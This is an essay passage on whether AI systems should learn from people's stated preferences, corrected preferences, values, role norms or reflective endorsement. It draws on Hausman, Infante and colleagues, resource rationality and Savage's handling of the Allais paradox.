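The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can often identify a mistake without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets eating cake, we can say that he would prefer fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe also values small pleasures and thinks that people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money for it and had to eat fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. Hausman's argument works only if we already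 trust Joe's regret at the mirror over the regret he might have felt in the cafeteria.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a fuller defence, which defines a person's corrected preferences without assuming that a hidden process produces them. They are the preferences the person would have if their beliefs, intentions and preferences were made consistent with as little change as possible. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit and knows that the choice is his, but intends to eat cake. Changing his intention to eat cake would make his attitudes consistent.

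This answers the complaint that nobody has an inner rational agent. However, the paper acknowledges that several changes may be equally small. Suppose a student who owns a mug would not sell it for less than $7, but if she didn't own one, she would choose any sum above $3 over a mug. She could become consistent by raising the $3 or lowering the $7. The defence therefore shows that the idea of a corrected preference makes sense, but not that everyone has exactly one.

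A more cautious method, which Infante and colleagues attribute to Bernheim and Rangel, keeps only the preferences that hold in every setting. This student always prefers the mug to $2 and $8 to the mug, but her preference at $5 depends on how somebody asks. A machine acting for her could accept $8, refuse $2, and ask her about offers in between.

### Values and roles in place of preferences

The AI researchers in this debate rarely say what they mean by a value. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define the term and use preferences as a substitute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against this practice and rejects four theses behind it:

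- People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should do so too.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

The main argument against the first thesis is that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A preference only ranks two options. It doesn't show whether someone chose a film for its beauty or its humour, so it is a poor guide to what they would want from a new film.

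People may also have values they can't measure on one scale. The paper describes someone who could stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, but it doesn't follow that the two are equally good. If they were, adding $100 to one would make the person prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this kind of indecision because it has to rank one option higher or score them the same.

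The paper proposes aligning AI systems with norms suited to their roles. A good assistant would help this person understand the choice without pretending to know which country is better. It would respect the user's values even when an immediate request conflicts with them, and might refuse to help an angry user hurt somebody. The paper points out that RLHF already works partly this way, since developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than what they would like for themselves.

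The paper still accepts that reward functions suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost, and that a general assistant has to learn what each user prefers. An assistant that respects the smoker's values must therefore work out whether those values include smoking. A norm can require it to ask her and not to manipulate her, but can't determine whether it should trust her craving or her regret.

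Judgements about norms can be unstable too. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and zero to a similar request worded differently. The paper says that society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant. Public discussion may produce more careful norms than individual ratings do, but the wording of the question will still influence participants.

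Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the fact that AI systems help shape the preferences they serve. They propose treating alignment as guiding how preferences change over time. This avoids assuming that preferences are fixed, but it needs a standard for telling good changes from bad ones. Without one, a recommender could be considered successful for teaching people to want whatever it already offers.

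### When a bias is a good use of limited thought

Under resource rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends for modelling people with limited time and thought, a person should use the method of deciding, m, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\text{choice made by } m)] - \text{cost of using } m$$

where U is the value of the choice to the person. Habits, for example, can be worthwhile because they avoid the cost of making a new plan every time.

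Suppose anchoring makes a buyer's first guess at the value of some chocolates €16 too high. Each minute of thought halves the error, and every euro of error costs one euro. If a minute of the buyer's time is worth €3, the total cost is €11 after one minute of thought, €10 after two and €11 after three. The buyer should stop after two minutes, when the guess is still €4 too high.

The remaining €4 is an error by the standard of perfect accuracy. But a buyer who thinks at this speed and values time this highly could not have done better overall, so the error does not show that the buyer was careless. There is still no reason for a machine that can do the same calculation with almost no time or effort to copy the error, because the buyer tolerated it only to save time.

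The theory doesn't show what the buyer values, because the calculation started from the buyer's values for time and chocolate, and different values could have produced the same bid. A buyer whose time is worth €1.50 a minute should think for three minutes and bid €2 too high. If the chocolates are also worth €2 more to this buyer, the bid will be the same as the first buyer's. Measuring how long each person thought could distinguish the two buyers, as response times did in Xing's data on tilted bars.

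Resource rationality can also be used to excuse too many biases, because explaining why a bias exists doesn't show that the person wants to keep it. The smoker may save effort by following her habit, but she might not choose it if quitting were easier.

### What people would endorse on reflection

A common alternative is to ask what people would endorse if they had full information and time to think. This differs from defining values by the feelings attached to them, because people can have a strong feeling and still reject it. This test also gives different answers for anchoring, loss aversion and love of family.

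Anchoring is the easiest case. Suppose the digits of a buyer's social security number raise their bid for some chocolates from €10 to €20. Hardly anyone would defend the increase, but disregarding the digits doesn't reveal the right price. The buyer may never have had a price in mind, beyond a sense that €5 is cheap and €30 is too much. A machine bidding for them should ignore the digits and remain unsure about prices between €10 and €20.

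Whether loss aversion is a bias or part of someone's preferences depends on what they stand to lose. Few students would insist that a mug became twice as valuable when an experimenter handed it to them. But a family might refuse to sell their home for twice what they would pay for an identical house next door, because their children grew up in it. They could understand loss aversion and still refuse. A learner that removed loss aversion everywhere would estimate the mug's value more accurately but underestimate what the home means to the family.

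Most people would probably defend grief and partiality towards their family. If a doctor offered a widow a pill that would end her grief with no side effects, she might refuse it because grieving is part of how she loves her husband. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly treats a parent's concern for a child as part of what shapes the parent's preferences, not just as a means to something else. A learner that treated such feelings as errors would discard some of the things people care about most.

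Endorsing a feeling doesn't mean endorsing everything it leads to. A widow may endorse her grief but later regret selling the house in the first month after the funeral. A father may think it right to rescue his own child first from a fire, but wrong to give that child a job over a better candidate. People also disagree about such judgements, since a strict believer in impartiality might think it wrong for the father to favour his child even in the fire.

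### How the setting shapes reflection

Even careful reflection can depend on how a problem is described. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop expected utility theory, worked through a version of the Allais paradox. The first problem offers a choice between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second offers a choice between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Savage at first preferred the certain money in the first problem and the chance at the larger prize in the second, a combination that violated his own theory.

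Savage then described the prizes as the results of drawing one of 100 lottery tickets:

| Ticket | First problem: certain money | First problem: gamble | Second problem: 11% chance | Second problem: 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option someone picks, so only the first 11 matter, and for those the two problems are identical. Savage asked whether it would be worth giving up $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of winning $2.5 million, decided it would not, and reversed the second choice to match the first.

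Savage regarded this as correcting an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had only added a third way of asking the question and chosen to trust it most. Someone who felt surer about the second problem could have reversed the first choice instead and been just as consistent. Savage therefore reached a preference he could accept on reflection, but not necessarily one he already had.

One suggested remedy is to let people choose the setting that best represents their true selves. Infante and colleagues object that Joe's idea of his true self may also change between the cafeteria and the mirror. A better check is to have people reflect in several settings and see which judgements stay the same. The father would probably want to rescue his child first whether he was calm or upset, and however somebody described the fire. Joe's choice between cake and fruit might change with each setting.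 For choices like Joe's, whoever picks the setting also helps decide what the person will want.
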